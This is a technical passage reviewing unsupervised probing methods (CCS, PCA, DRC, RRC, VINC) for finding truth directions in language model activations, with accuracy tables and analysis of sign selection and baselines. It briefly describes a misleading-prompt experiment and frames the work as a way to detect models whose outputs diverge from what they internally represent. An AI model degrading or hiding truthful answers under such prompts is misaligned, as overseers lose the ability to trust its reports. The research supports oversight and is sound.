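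The confidence loss counteracts this by favouring large projections, which occur along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem checked this on the film reviews by comparing the fitted probes with the principal components of the activations. Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no overlap with the first few components, whereas those trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

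Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should have *relative* contrast consistency, meaning that the sum of the two projections should be small compared with how much the projections vary in general. CCS approximates this but favors high variance, which helps when truth is one of the strongest features and hurts otherwise. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* had earlier rebuilt the objective from the midpoint and displacement of each pair, which are the same sums and differences. The ablation covers one model and five datasets on which CCS already succeeded, so it doesn't show which loss matters on harder ones. On these five, a preference for prominent directions explains most of the accuracy, and the logical constraint adds a little.

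### The 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues ran CCS on six models of three designs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once and do not generate any. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it, as today's chatbots do. The ten datasets covered film and product reviews, topics of articles, story endings, common sense, reading comprehension, and whether one text implies another. From most datasets, they used 1,000 questions, 60% to fit the probe and 40% to test it. Each question appeared in about nine differently worded templates.

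The main comparison was with the models' own zero-shot answers, given without solved examples in the prompt. The researchers counted whichever option the model gave the higher probability as its answer. Many models favour one word regardless of the question. Calibration, which evens out the two options, raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. It suits these datasets particularly well because their labels are balanced.

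RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot answer questions without further training. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both on MNLI, a large dataset labelled for whether one sentence follows from another, and fitted CCS probes to the fine-tuned models as well. Fitting these probes used no labels, but the models had already been trained on human judgements about something close to truth.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Share of gap closed by CCS |
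|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 79% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 42% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 62% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% | 63% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is how far CCS got from 50% towards the ceiling. The table leaves out T0, whose training covered most of these datasets. T0's own answers reached 90.5%, and CCS reached 77.6%.

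CCS's average advantage of four points over zero-shot answers combines very different results across models. On T5 the advantage was 12.7 points, while on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the model's zero-shot answers. Without T5, the average advantage falls to just under two points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, based on 3,800 test questions, so the advantage is unlikely to be an accident of which questions they drew. But with so few models, we can't conclude that a seventh would have the same advantage.

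Fitting a single probe to all ten datasets at once changed the average very little, from 71.2% to 71.5%. T0 was the exception, rising to 84.8%.

CCS was also less sensitive to wording than calibrated zero-shot answers. Across templates for the same dataset, the standard deviation of its accuracy averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot. Logical consistency may explain little of this difference, because the labelled probe's accuracy varied even less, at 2.4 points. Both probes were trained on all of a dataset's templates together, while the zero-shot method handled each template separately.

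#### Transfer and small samples

A probe with high accuracy on one dataset might have learned some quirk of it, such as which option tends to be right. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on every other, including tasks with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2% from training and testing on the same dataset. The researchers speculate that easy tasks make good training data because right and wrong answers differ more clearly in the activations. Training on film reviews and training on encyclopedia topics gave similar accuracy, which suggests that the directions the probes learned work similarly.

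The researchers normalised each dataset with its own averages, which helped these probes transfer. Using a probe on a new task in this way therefore requires a batch of unlabelled questions from that task, because a single question doesn't provide an average to subtract.

Burns and colleagues also tested CCS with very few pairs, training on 1, 2, 4 and more, drawing each sample 32 times and averaging the results. CCS did better with more data but sometimes did well with a single pair, although results varied greatly between datasets. A single pair cannot be normalised by itself, because subtracting an activation from itself leaves zero, so the averages used for normalisation must have come from more than one question. The researchers also trained on the template with the best zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, which requires labels to identify. The test does support the claim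 that the direction is easy to find. If truth is the main thing left in the difference between two normalised activations, a single difference already points roughly in the right direction.

#### Misleading prefixes

The experiment closest to the original motivation used the misleading prefix described earlier. The prefix lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers by 9.5 points but did not lower the CCS probe's accuracy. Burns and colleagues built it from seven questions with absurd answers, including that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon, that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, and that the square root of a banana is 42.

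The prefix had a smaller effect on the other models. The accuracy of GPT-J's own answers rose from 56.0% to 59.2%, while CCS accuracy on DeBERTa fell from 78.5% to 75.4%. On average across the five models, CCS accuracy stayed at 71.2% and calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.4%.

The prefix also probably did not induce falsehood, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues looked at which tokens UnifiedQA considered most likely after a film review. The two answer words came first without the prefix, but with it many of the most likely tokens were numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. They treat this as some evidence that the model imitated its false context, but a number is an irrelevant answer to a question about sentiment, not a false one. The result shows that a probe can keep working when one model's output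 degrades. Burns and colleagues say they did not test a model that lies or deceives, because they knew of no suitable setup at the time.

### Autoregressive models

GPT-J matters more than its place in the table suggests, because it is the only one of the six models with the design that later became standard. CCS reached 61.7% on it, while a labelled probe on the same activations reached 78.1%, so the information was there in linear form and CCS missed more than half of it. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger advises people who want clean results to use UnifiedQA and avoid GPT models. RoBERTa complicates this advice, because it is not autoregressive and CCS closed an equally small share of the gap to the labelled probe on it.

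Part of the trouble may have been in the code. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of corrections, notes that one version of the code mistakenly added a space and an end-of-text marker to every GPT-J input. With that version, a researcher who reads the last token reads the marker instead of the answer. If the published GPT-J results came from this code, the marker could have lowered them. The list also includes a missing sigmoid in the linear probe, without which the outputs are not probabilities. The code also did not rescale the activations by default. According to the list, rescaling matters a lot with even slight regularisation, although Burns and colleagues had called it inessential.

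The choice of layer probably contributed too, since the suffix tests described earlier disturbed CCS much more at GPT-J's last layer than eight layers before it. Burns replied by comparing this to his own result that middle layers are less affected by a misleading prompt, and said he would like to see more work on what happens in autoregressive models.

In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023), Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated which factors make CCS perform poorly on autoregressive models and report improving it there, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. They also studied the effect of putting several solved examples before the question. Finally, they compared CCS with early exit, which reads the model's answer from a middle layer instead of the last one. Early exit is a fairer comparison than the final output because a middle layer may hold a better answer before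 later layers change it.

Later experiments show that CCS can work on autoregressive models. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* applied it to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and got high accuracy on film reviews with an ordinary prompt. At layer 30 of 80, however, CCS's results varied more between random starts than those of simpler methods such as PCA and clustering.

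Schouten and Bloem give the most complete results, from nine datasets on Llama-2-7b. The results were much weaker outside the five datasets in their ablation. CCS averaged 59% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. On SNLI, which also tests implication, it averaged 71%, but runs from different starting points ranged from 49% to 90%. Reading the activation at the full stop instead of the answer narrowed this range to between 81% and 93%.

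A single training run on SNLI could therefore have produced anything from a probe with chance accuracy to a good classifier. Training ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss helps only if that probe tends to be accurate, which it may not be when several features fit the pairs equally well. The low score on COPA was not entirely due to the model, because another direction in the same activations classified 70% of the questions correctly. These results suggest that CCS's performance depends on the task as well as the architecture. On simple facts and sentiment, CCS works very reliably on an autoregressive model.

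### Software

*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package that people can now use instead of the early code. The package contains the original CCS and an improved version. It downloads a model and a dataset, extracts the activations, fits a probe at each layer and saves its accuracy on held-out questions. It also trains logistic regression probes, so users can compare the label-free result with the supervised ceiling.

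The improved version replaces Adam with L-BFGS, an optimiser that trains faster because it estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps. It also adds Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's raw score by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Laurito and colleagues introduce the scaling to avoid the sign ambiguity of the original, since a negative factor reverses the sign. People normally fit Platt scaling to labelled examples, so anyone claiming a label-free result should check what data determined the factor.

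By default, the package fits VINC instead of CCS. VINC is a faster method based on variance that has an exact solution and needs no random starts.

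## Fitting a direction by variance

VINC is one of several methods that replace the two CCS losses with a measure of variance. These methods start from the same normalised activations as CCS and find the direction along which the two halves of a pair differ most. On the 2022 datasets, the simplest of them came within about a point of CCS. This supports the suggestion that much of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs.

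### Clustering the differences

Burns and colleagues tested two such methods alongside CCS, under the name contrastive representation clustering. Both begin by subtracting one half of each pair from the other:

d = h̃⁺ − h̃⁻

In the earlier example with four questions, d is (0, 2) when the right answer is yes and (0, −2) when it is no. All of the variance lies along the second axis, so PCA returns that axis, and a threshold at zero sorts the questions by their right answers. With real activations, the first method likewise runs PCA on the differences, projects each difference onto the top component and splits the questions at zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues had done much the same with gender pairs, but they needed people to choose the pairs.

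PCA's dependence on units, noted earlier, is a drawback here because a network's behaviour does not fix them. A model could stretch one direction tenfold and shrink the next layer's weights to compensate, without changing its output. The second method therefore looks for a direction along which the projections form two separate clumps, however far apart they are. Burns and colleagues call it bimodal salience search. For projections s = θ·d, it minimises

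loss = (variance of s below 0 + variance of s at or above 0) / variance of all s

Suppose four questions project to −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 along one direction, and to −9, −1, 1 and 9 along another. The variances are 4.01 and 41, so PCA selects the second direction. Along the first direction, the projections on each side of zero have a variance of 0.01, which gives a loss of 0.005. Along the second, each side has a variance of 16 and the loss is 0.78, so the clump-seeking method selects the first. Multiplying all the projections by ten changes neither loss. A bell-shaped spread with no gap has a loss of about 0.73, and an even spread has a loss of 0.5. A direction with a loss near these values does not separate the questions into two groups.

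Unlike PCA, this loss has no exact solution, so the researchers minimised it by gradient descent from 20 random directions and kept the best result. Like CCS, the method therefore depends on its starting points.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| PCA on differences | 65.7% | 77.0% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
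| Two-clump search | 63.6% | 77.9% | 61.9% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 70.2% |

Both alternatives achieve about 95% of CCS's gain over the 50% accuracy of guessing. CCS leads by one point, hardly more than the 0.8 points that Burns and colleagues give as an upper bound on the standard error, and it is not the best method on every model. Its accuracy varies slightly less across prompt templates, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the two-clump search and 4.1 for PCA.

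PCA did much worse than the other two methods on T0, which the averages again leave out. It reached 65.3%, while CCS reached 77.6% and the two-clump search 79.0%. Evidently, the direction of greatest variance often did not separate right answers from wrong ones, although a direction that did so existed. PCA was also slightly less robust to the misleading prefix on UnifiedQA. The prefix lowered its accuracy from 78.8% to 76.7%, while the accuracy of the two-clump search rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, much as that of CCS did.

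### Why PCA comes so close

PCA seems to know nothing about logic, but some algebra shows that it rewards the same two properties as CCS when it runs on pair differences. Pick a direction θ, and let x and y be the scores of the "Yes" half and the "No" half along it:

x = θ·h̃⁺ and y = θ·h̃⁻

PCA chooses the direction of length one that maximises the variance of x − y. Write E for the average over all questions. Normalisation makes E[x] and E[y] zero, so the variance is simply the average square of x − y:

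Var(x − y) = E[(x − y)²] = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero in either direction, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is positive when x and y tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, who read the last term as encouraging a statement and its negation to get opposite scores. Their method VINC, short for variance, invariance and negative covariance, adds to the PCA objective the property that two paraphrases of a statement should get about the same score, since rewording a statement does not change whether it is true. Fitting VINC is still an eigenvalue problem, but it requires several phrasings of each question.

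The decomposition shows that PCA has a consistency term of its own. The small gap between PCA and CCS therefore suggests that the particular form of the CCS losses matters little once the contrast pairs are in place, not that consistency is irrelevant. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* tests several loss functions on the same pairs and reaches the same conclusion. In its experiments, even directions drawn at random averaged 64% accuracy.

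PCA and CCS still differ in two ways. PCA squares the scores, so a question with a score of 10 counts a hundred times as much as one with a score of 1, whereas the sigmoid in CCS flattens both towards the same limit. PCA is also unaffected by where the two halves of a pair lie relative to zero. The scores 1.0 and −0.8 differ by 1.8, as do 2.8 and 1.0, so both pairs contribute 3.24 to the variance, even though both scores in the second pair are positive.

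CCS fits a bias term, which PCA lacks. The bias is a less plausible explanation for the gap, because it can affect a CCS probe's answers only by changing how the probe is trained.

#### How far the two methods agree

Two methods with similar average accuracy may answer different questions correctly. If two probes were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* compared the agreement between CCS and PCA with this kind of baseline, using their measured accuracies and averaging over ten CCS runs. The two methods agreed more often than the baseline in every case. The paper presents this as evidence that the consistency condition contributes little.

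But agreement above chance is weak evidence, because some questions are harder for the model than others, and any two probes that read the same feature will tend to fail on the same ones. A labelled probe might well agree with CCS more often than chance too, and that wouldn't show that labels contribute little. The same paper's tests on Chinchilla provide stronger evidence, since PCA and k-means clustering generally matched or beat CCS across the layers examined. K-means divides the differences into two groups around two central points, and in these experiments it behaved almost exactly like PCA.

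The two methods give similar answers but find different directions. *Comparing Optimization Targets* measured the cosine similarity between probes on four sets of activations from three models. CCS probes from different random starts averaged 0.78 with one another but 0.17 with the PCA direction. Random directions averaged 0.02. Agreement on answers is therefore poor evidence that two probes have found the same vector, which matters to anyone who wants to add the vector back into the model.

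### Consistency relative to size

Schouten and Bloem checked whether the two changes meant to rescue the consistency loss in their ablation, described above, had damaged the training itself. They applied both changes to full CCS, and its accuracy stayed within a point of the original on all five datasets.

They give two reasons why the high-variance directions that the confidence loss favours make better probes. First, the way people build contrast pairs tends to make the intended feature one of the strongest in the data, especially at the answer token. Second, as noted above, the consistency loss is small wherever the scores are small. Comparing one pair of scores along each of two directions also suggests a remedy:

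| | x = 1.0, y = −0.8 | x = 0.05, y = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.731 and 0.310 | 0.512 and 0.512 |
| Consistency loss | 0.0017 | 0.0006 |
| (x + y)² | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| x² + y² | 1.64 | 0.005 |
| (x + y)² / (x² + y²) | 0.024 | 2 |

The consistency loss and the squared sum both rank the second direction as better, even though it puts both halves of the pair on the same side of zero. Dividing the squared sum by the size of the scores reverses the ranking. The resulting ratio is zero when the scores are exactly opposite, one when they are unrelated on average, and two when they are equal. Along the second direction the ratio is two, the worst possible value.

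Schouten and Bloem therefore build the comparison with size into the objective, instead of relying on the confidence loss to favour large scores.

#### The sum and difference matrices

Place the normalised "Yes" activations in a matrix X⁺ with one row per question, and the "No" activations in X⁻ in the same order. Schouten and Bloem combine them into two further matrices:

C = X⁺ + X⁻ and D = X⁺ − X⁻

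They call C the commonality matrix, since adding the halves cancels the features that flip and keeps the ones they share. D, the displacement matrix, keeps the features that flip instead. With perfect data and a perfectly linear feature, the right direction would give a sum of zero for every question, and every row of D would be a multiple of one vector. Real activations meet neither condition, so the method looks for the direction that comes closest. It compares C or D with X, which stacks the rows of X⁺ on top of the rows of X⁻ and so captures how much the activations vary overall.

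The first method, difference-relative contrast (DRC), subtracts one variance from the other:

(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn

A vector n that solves this equation is an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix in brackets stretches or shrinks without turning it. The eigenvalue λ is the factor. For an eigenvector of length one, λ has a simple meaning in terms of the scores, with Σ standing for a sum over questions:

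λ = Σ(x + y)² − Σ(x² + y²) = 2Σxy

The best direction has the most negative eigenvalue λ, because its scores are large and opposite in sign. The pair in the left column of the table contributes −1.6, and the pair in the right column contributes 0.005. Using D instead of C changes only the sign of λ, so the best direction then has the largest λ.

DRC is therefore PCA on the differences with the two confidence terms removed. PCA maximises Σx² + Σy² − 2Σxy, and DRC maximises −2Σxy alone. The removed terms matter when the two halves vary strongly but independently along some direction. Suppose that along a truth direction, one of x and y is always 1 and the other is −1, while along another direction they are unrelated and each has a variance of 3. Per question, PCA scores the truth direction 4 and the other direction 6, so it selects the wrong one. DRC scores them 2 and 0, so it selects the truth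 direction.

DRC also has a geometric interpretation. If we reflect each "No" activation across the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to n, the squared distance between the reflection and the matching "Yes" activation is a constant plus 4xy. The DRC direction is the n that minimises the sum of these squared distances over all pairs. Contrast-consistent reflection, an earlier method by Schouten and other colleagues, had the same goal but used a slightly different measure of distance.

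The second method, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), divides the variances:

CᵀC n = λ XᵀX n, so λ = Σ(x + y)² / Σ(x² + y²)

RRC minimizes the ratio in the last row of the table, taken over all the questions. Stretching a direction changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so RRC gives no advantage to prominent features. DRC still gives them some advantage, because −2Σxy grows with the size of the scores.

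Because RRC ignores size, it needs either more data than dimensions or a prior step that limits the directions it may use. Each Llama-2-7b activation has 4,096 numbers, but a dataset of 600 pairs provides only 1,200 activations. With so few, there will normally be many directions along which the two halves of every training pair cancel exactly by chance, and all of them have a perfect ratio of zero.

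Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to get two different directions from C and D, one that separates true from false statements and one that moves an activation from false to true. But DRC and RRC each return the same directions for C as for D, in reverse order, so neither method can distinguish the two kinds of direction.

#### The midpoint-displacement loss

The CCS variant in *Comparing Optimization Targets* combines the same sums and differences, using an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the eigenvalues above):

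loss = λE[(x + y)²] − (1 − λ)E[(x − y)²]

The first term penalises a midpoint far from zero, and the second rewards displacement between the halves. At λ = 0, the loss is PCA on the differences. At λ = 0.5, it equals E[2xy], which is the DRC objective. The value of λ that best reproduced the directions found by CCS was always at least 0.9, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those from CCS. CCS therefore resembles a method that puts nearly all its weight on the first term, which PCA leaves out.

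On these activations, CCS averaged 71% over five datasets, PCA 73% and the new loss 76%. The 76% is not a label-free result, because choosing λ required labels. The better method also varied by model, and no single balance between sum and difference suited them all. On DeBERTa, PCA beat CCS by 86% to 77%, mostly because CCS got exactly 50% on news topics, where PCA got 82.5%. On the decoder of UnifiedQA, CCS beat PCA by 83% to 75%.

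### Results of the exact methods

Schouten and Bloem compared DRC and RRC with PCA and with 30 runs of CCS, at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They read each dataset at two positions, the answer token and the full stop after it. The table shows results for eight of their nine datasets, using the median run for CCS. RRC was generally within a point or two of DRC.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | DRC, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | DRC, full stop |
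|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Translations | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 87% | 87% | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| SNLI | 86% | 77% | 82% | 85% | 81% | 87% |
| COPA | 55% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| RTE | 50% | 49% | 50% | 57% | 58% | 58% |

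At the answer token, PCA does as well as any other method on the five easy datasets. At the full stop, it drops to near chance on three of them, while DRC and CCS lose little or no accuracy. The differences still contain the truth direction, but some other direction has more variance. PCA's second component classifies 97% of the city statements and 92% of the Amazon reviews correctly, and its fourth component classifies 94% of the comparisons correctly. Schouten and Bloem think the likely cause is that PCA selects directions with high overall variance, which fits the example above in which the two halves vary strongly but independently. They do not identify what the higher-variance directions represent.

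The results on SNLI are less favourable to the exact methods. At the answer token, DRC reached 82% and RRC only 73%, against a CCS median of 86%. But the worst CCS run got 49%, while DRC gives the same result every time because it has only one solution. That solution can still be a poor direction, as it is for the exact methods on COPA and RTE.

These results all come from one layer of one model released in 2023. DRC and CCS agree so closely on the easy datasets that the agreement probably reflects something general about the two objectives. The size of PCA's failure at the full stop might be specific to this model, since it depends on what else the model represents there.

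### What the eigenvalues diagnose

An eigenvalue problem returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. If the pairs differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest for each dataset. The Amazon reviews had a single dominant value, COPA had two that stood out, and on SNLI the values fell off gradually. CCS gave different results from run to run on the datasets with flatter lists. The root of that instability was therefore the pairs, not the random starts. The pairs contained several features that flip, and each run could settle on a different one.

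On COPA, the researchers followed up such a warning by projecting the activations onto the first direction and reading the questions with the most extreme scores. In one question, a host served dinner to his guests, and the task is to pick the more likely effect. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2, and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In another, a scientist conducted an experiment. Fabricating her data scored 3.9, and validating her theory scored −2.9. The unpleasant option scored high whether or not it was the more plausible one. Both scores were close to zero when neither option was much nicer than the other, such as when someone pushes the gas pedal and either the car accelerates or its door opens.

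So the first direction seems to represent sentiment, which normalisation cannot remove because the nicer option is sometimes the first and sometimes the second. The second direction is the one that answered 70% of the questions correctly, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, at 68%. The components from ordinary PCA contained almost the same information. The first scored 54% on COPA and 49% on RTE, and the second scored 71% on COPA and 68% on RTE.

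A user could not necessarily have got 70% without labels, because the eigenvalues narrow the choice to two directions but don't identify which one is truth. Someone has to read the extreme examples and recognise the pattern, which worked here because sentiment is easy to spot. Choosing the second direction this way is a small amount of supervision, comparable to choosing a sign. It also requires people to understand the examples, which they may not be able to do for the hardest questions where researchers want label-free methods.

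Researchers can also use the same technique to look for several features deliberately. Schouten and Bloem took statements about cities in four versions, with the right or the wrong country and with or without "not". They looked for directions along which the activations differ, using all six pairs of versions. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the city and country match, regardless of "not", and the third by whether "not" was present. The first two correspond to the vectors g and q in the earlier table about Paris, but the algorithm found them without labels for which statements are true. The three directions are at right angles because of the method, so this isn't a discovery about Llama-2. They are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, and such a matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

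### Which method to try first

DRC is the best starting point for a new model and new questions. It takes one call to a standard eigenvalue routine, has no learning rate or random start to choose, and matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable. Plain PCA on the differences is just as quick and has a longer record across models, but its results at the full stop make it a risky default when reading a token other than the answer. If DRC and PCA disagree on many questions, some direction probably has high variance without being consistent, and DRC is the safer choice.

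The eigenvalues are worth checking before the accuracy. Their relative sizes matter more than their raw values, because DRC's eigenvalues grow with the size of the activations and so can't be compared directly between layers or models. The RRC ratio always lies between 0 and 2, so it is better for such comparisons when there are enough pairs to estimate it.

CCS is still useful as a check. Ten runs take little time, and if they give different results, that points to the same problem as a flat list of eigenvalues. When two or three eigenvalues stand out, the user can read a few dozen of the most extreme questions along each direction before deciding whether any direction is about truth. If sentiment or length dominates, rewriting the pairs so that both options are equally pleasant or equally long will probably help more than changing the fitting method.

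## Settling the sign and comparing with baselines

CCS, PCA and DRC divide the questions into two groups without identifying which group is true. Reversing a probe's sign turns an accuracy of 30% into 70%, so a researcher has to pick a sign before reporting accuracy. How they pick it affects the chance level and the comparison with simpler methods.

### Taking the better of two labellings

Burns and colleagues kept the better of the two labellings on each test set. This choice takes one bit of information, which comes from the same labels that measure the accuracy. The practice is older than CCS, and *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) describes it for programs that group the uses of a word such as "line" by meaning. The groups have no names, so with three meanings there are six ways to match groups to meanings, and the evaluation keeps the best. In one example,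 one matching agrees with a human judge on three of ten uses and another agrees on seven, so the reported accuracy is 70%.

Keeping the higher of the two scores raises the chance level, because a guesser who gets three of ten questions right scores 70%. Coin flips average 62% on 10 questions, 54% on 100 and 52% on 400, the usual size of a test set in the 2022 experiments. A probe that tracks an irrelevant feature can score much higher. If question length happens to match the right answer 35% of the time, a length probe scores 65%. A probe that puts every question in one group scores 70% if 70% of the answers are the same. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their datasets.

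The rule also favours probes over zero-shot answers, which come with their own labels and can score below 50%. This matters most for models such as GPT-J, whose zero-shot answers are close to chance. Because the rule applies to each test set separately, it can also hide failures of transfer. If a probe trained on film reviews got 10% of news topics right using the sign from the reviews, the rule would count it as 90% accurate.

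Vicidomini chooses the sign on the training pairs and keeps it for the held-out pairs. This still takes one bit of supervision, but not from the test answers. The shuffled-label test described earlier measures how well this whole procedure scores by chance. On the well-known facts, 95% of its 200 runs scored below an AUROC of 0.664, and none reached the score with the real labels.

Someone could settle the sign with a few questions whose answers they know. If the probe is 80% accurate with the right sign, a majority vote over 11 such questions picks the right sign 99% of the time. If the probe is 60% accurate, the vote is right only 75% of the time. So a weak probe needs many more labels, even though the sign is a single bit.

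### Settling the sign by logic

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, using "and" and "or". Suppose a probe puts "The Sun is a star" in one group and "Cats are fish" in the other. If the grouping is right, exactly one of these statements is true, though the user doesn't need to know which. "The Sun is a star and cats are fish" is then false, and "The Sun is a star or cats are fish" is true. The user runs both compound statements through the model and the probe. The group where the probe puts the "and" statement is the false one.

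The probe could put a single compound statement in the wrong group, so it is safer to use many. The user can combine statements from the same group or from opposite groups, because "A and B" is true less often than its parts. If half of the statements are true and the user combines them at random, both parts are true in a quarter of the combinations. The smaller group of "and" statements should therefore be the true one. A probe that is right on 80% of these statements puts 35% of them in the true group (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), clearly less than half. At 60% accuracy the share is 45%, and it takes several hundred statements to distinguish that from half.

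du Plessis and Sugiyama (2013), in *Clustering Unclustered Data*, prove a more general result. Two unlabelled datasets are enough to classify balanced data if one class is more common in one dataset than in the other. Let π₁ and π₂ be the shares of true statements in the two datasets, and let T(x) and F(x) be the densities of true and false statements at a point x in activation space. The densities of the two datasets then differ by

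p₁(x) − p₂(x) = (π₁ − π₂) · [T(x) − F(x)]

Wherever the dataset with more true statements is denser, true statements outnumber false ones in balanced data. When random statements are combined, one quarter of the "and" combinations and three quarters of the "or" combinations are true, so the user knows that the "or" dataset contains more truths. The equation assumes that true statements look alike in both datasets and that false ones do too. This is doubtful here because "and" and "or" also change the activations in ways unrelated to truth.

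Normalisation can also remove the signal that the method needs. If the user builds every "and" statement from two opposite groups, all of them should be false, so subtracting their average subtracts the signal too. Normalising "and" and "or" questions together, in Yes/No form, avoids this because half of the batch is then true.

The method also requires a model that computes whether a compound statement is true, and a probe that can read the result. Bashkansky and colleagues used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. But *ccs on compound sentences*, which covers about 500 evaluations, found that in Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa. There was some transfer in Llama 3 70B. If a probe is at chance on compound sentences, the sizes of the groups it sorts them into carry no information about the sign. A dozen questions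 with known answers are a more reliable way to settle the sign, and for most purposes it matters little that the method is then no longer fully unsupervised.

### Random probes

Even an untrained probe can score well when its sign is chosen to give the higher accuracy on the test set. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger drew random unit vectors, as CCS does before training, and found that they averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets without any fitting. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J only on datasets where a labelled probe reached at least 90%, so this figure would probably be lower on harder questions.

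Some probability theory shows what 75% means. A random direction picks up a little of everything that varies between the halves of a pair. Let s be the share of that variance due to truth, and suppose the rest is spread over many directions. With the better sign for each probe, the average accuracy is

½ + arcsin(√s) / π

This gives 53% if truth accounts for 1% of the variance, 60% for 10% and 75% for 50%. On the easiest datasets, truth may therefore account for roughly half of the variance in the difference between the two sides of a normalised pair, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the method's accuracy comes from the pairs. The 64% average for random directions in *Comparing Optimization Targets* would correspond to truth accounting for about 18% of the variance.

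Burns agreed in the comments that random probes are a better baseline than 50%. He disagreed with Roger's view that the improvement is not huge, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes do this well for most models and datasets, and recalled seeing them perform close to chance in one narrow setting. UnifiedQA's training on question answering probably makes truth unusually prominent in its activations.

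### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger then asked whether CCS finds a unique direction. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, he fitted twenty CCS probes in sequence, each constrained to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, a procedure called recursive CCS. With all datasets combined, accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty probes. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% with the first probe to 91% with the second.

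This result bears on Burns's conjecture that a little extra information could single out the right truth-like feature. Picking one of twenty directions takes 4.3 bits. Roger argued that weighted sums of the twenty are often good probes too, so at least 20 bits are needed. Burns replied that the probes may be functionally equivalent, meaning they classify the questions in roughly the same way. Many different boundaries can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space.

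Roger gave an example of this in the comments. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). The probes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular to one another, but each classifies every statement correctly, so it makes no difference to a user which one CCS finds.

Perpendicular probes can also read different features. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, each 1 or −1, and each matches the truth of the statement 90% of the time, with independent errors. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are again equally accurate, but they agree on only 82% of statements. This lower agreement distinguishes them from probes that read the same feature, which accuracy alone cannot do. A majority vote would also help tell the two cases apart. With twenty probes that are each 91% accurate, the vote would almost always be right if their errors were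 independent, but would stay near 91% accuracy if they all read one feature. A commenter suggested combining the twenty probes, but Roger expected little gain and left the experiment to others.

So recursive CCS refutes the claim that truth can be read from only one direction, but not the claim that the model has a single truth feature. It also gives a reason not to interpret the exact vector that CCS returns. The squared cosines between one vector and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most one. Twenty such probes therefore have an average squared cosine of at most 0.05 with the difference in means, or any other candidate for the true direction, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.22 or less.

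### Removing the difference in means

Roger's next experiment seems to contradict the last one. He used labels to compute the average normalised activation of the true statements and of the false ones, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the result to a vector u of length one. He then removed that direction from every activation:

h′ = h̃ − (h̃·u) u

Removing the difference in means left nothing that a linear probe could use, and the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression fell to about 50%. Removing the CCS direction had lowered accuracy by one point.

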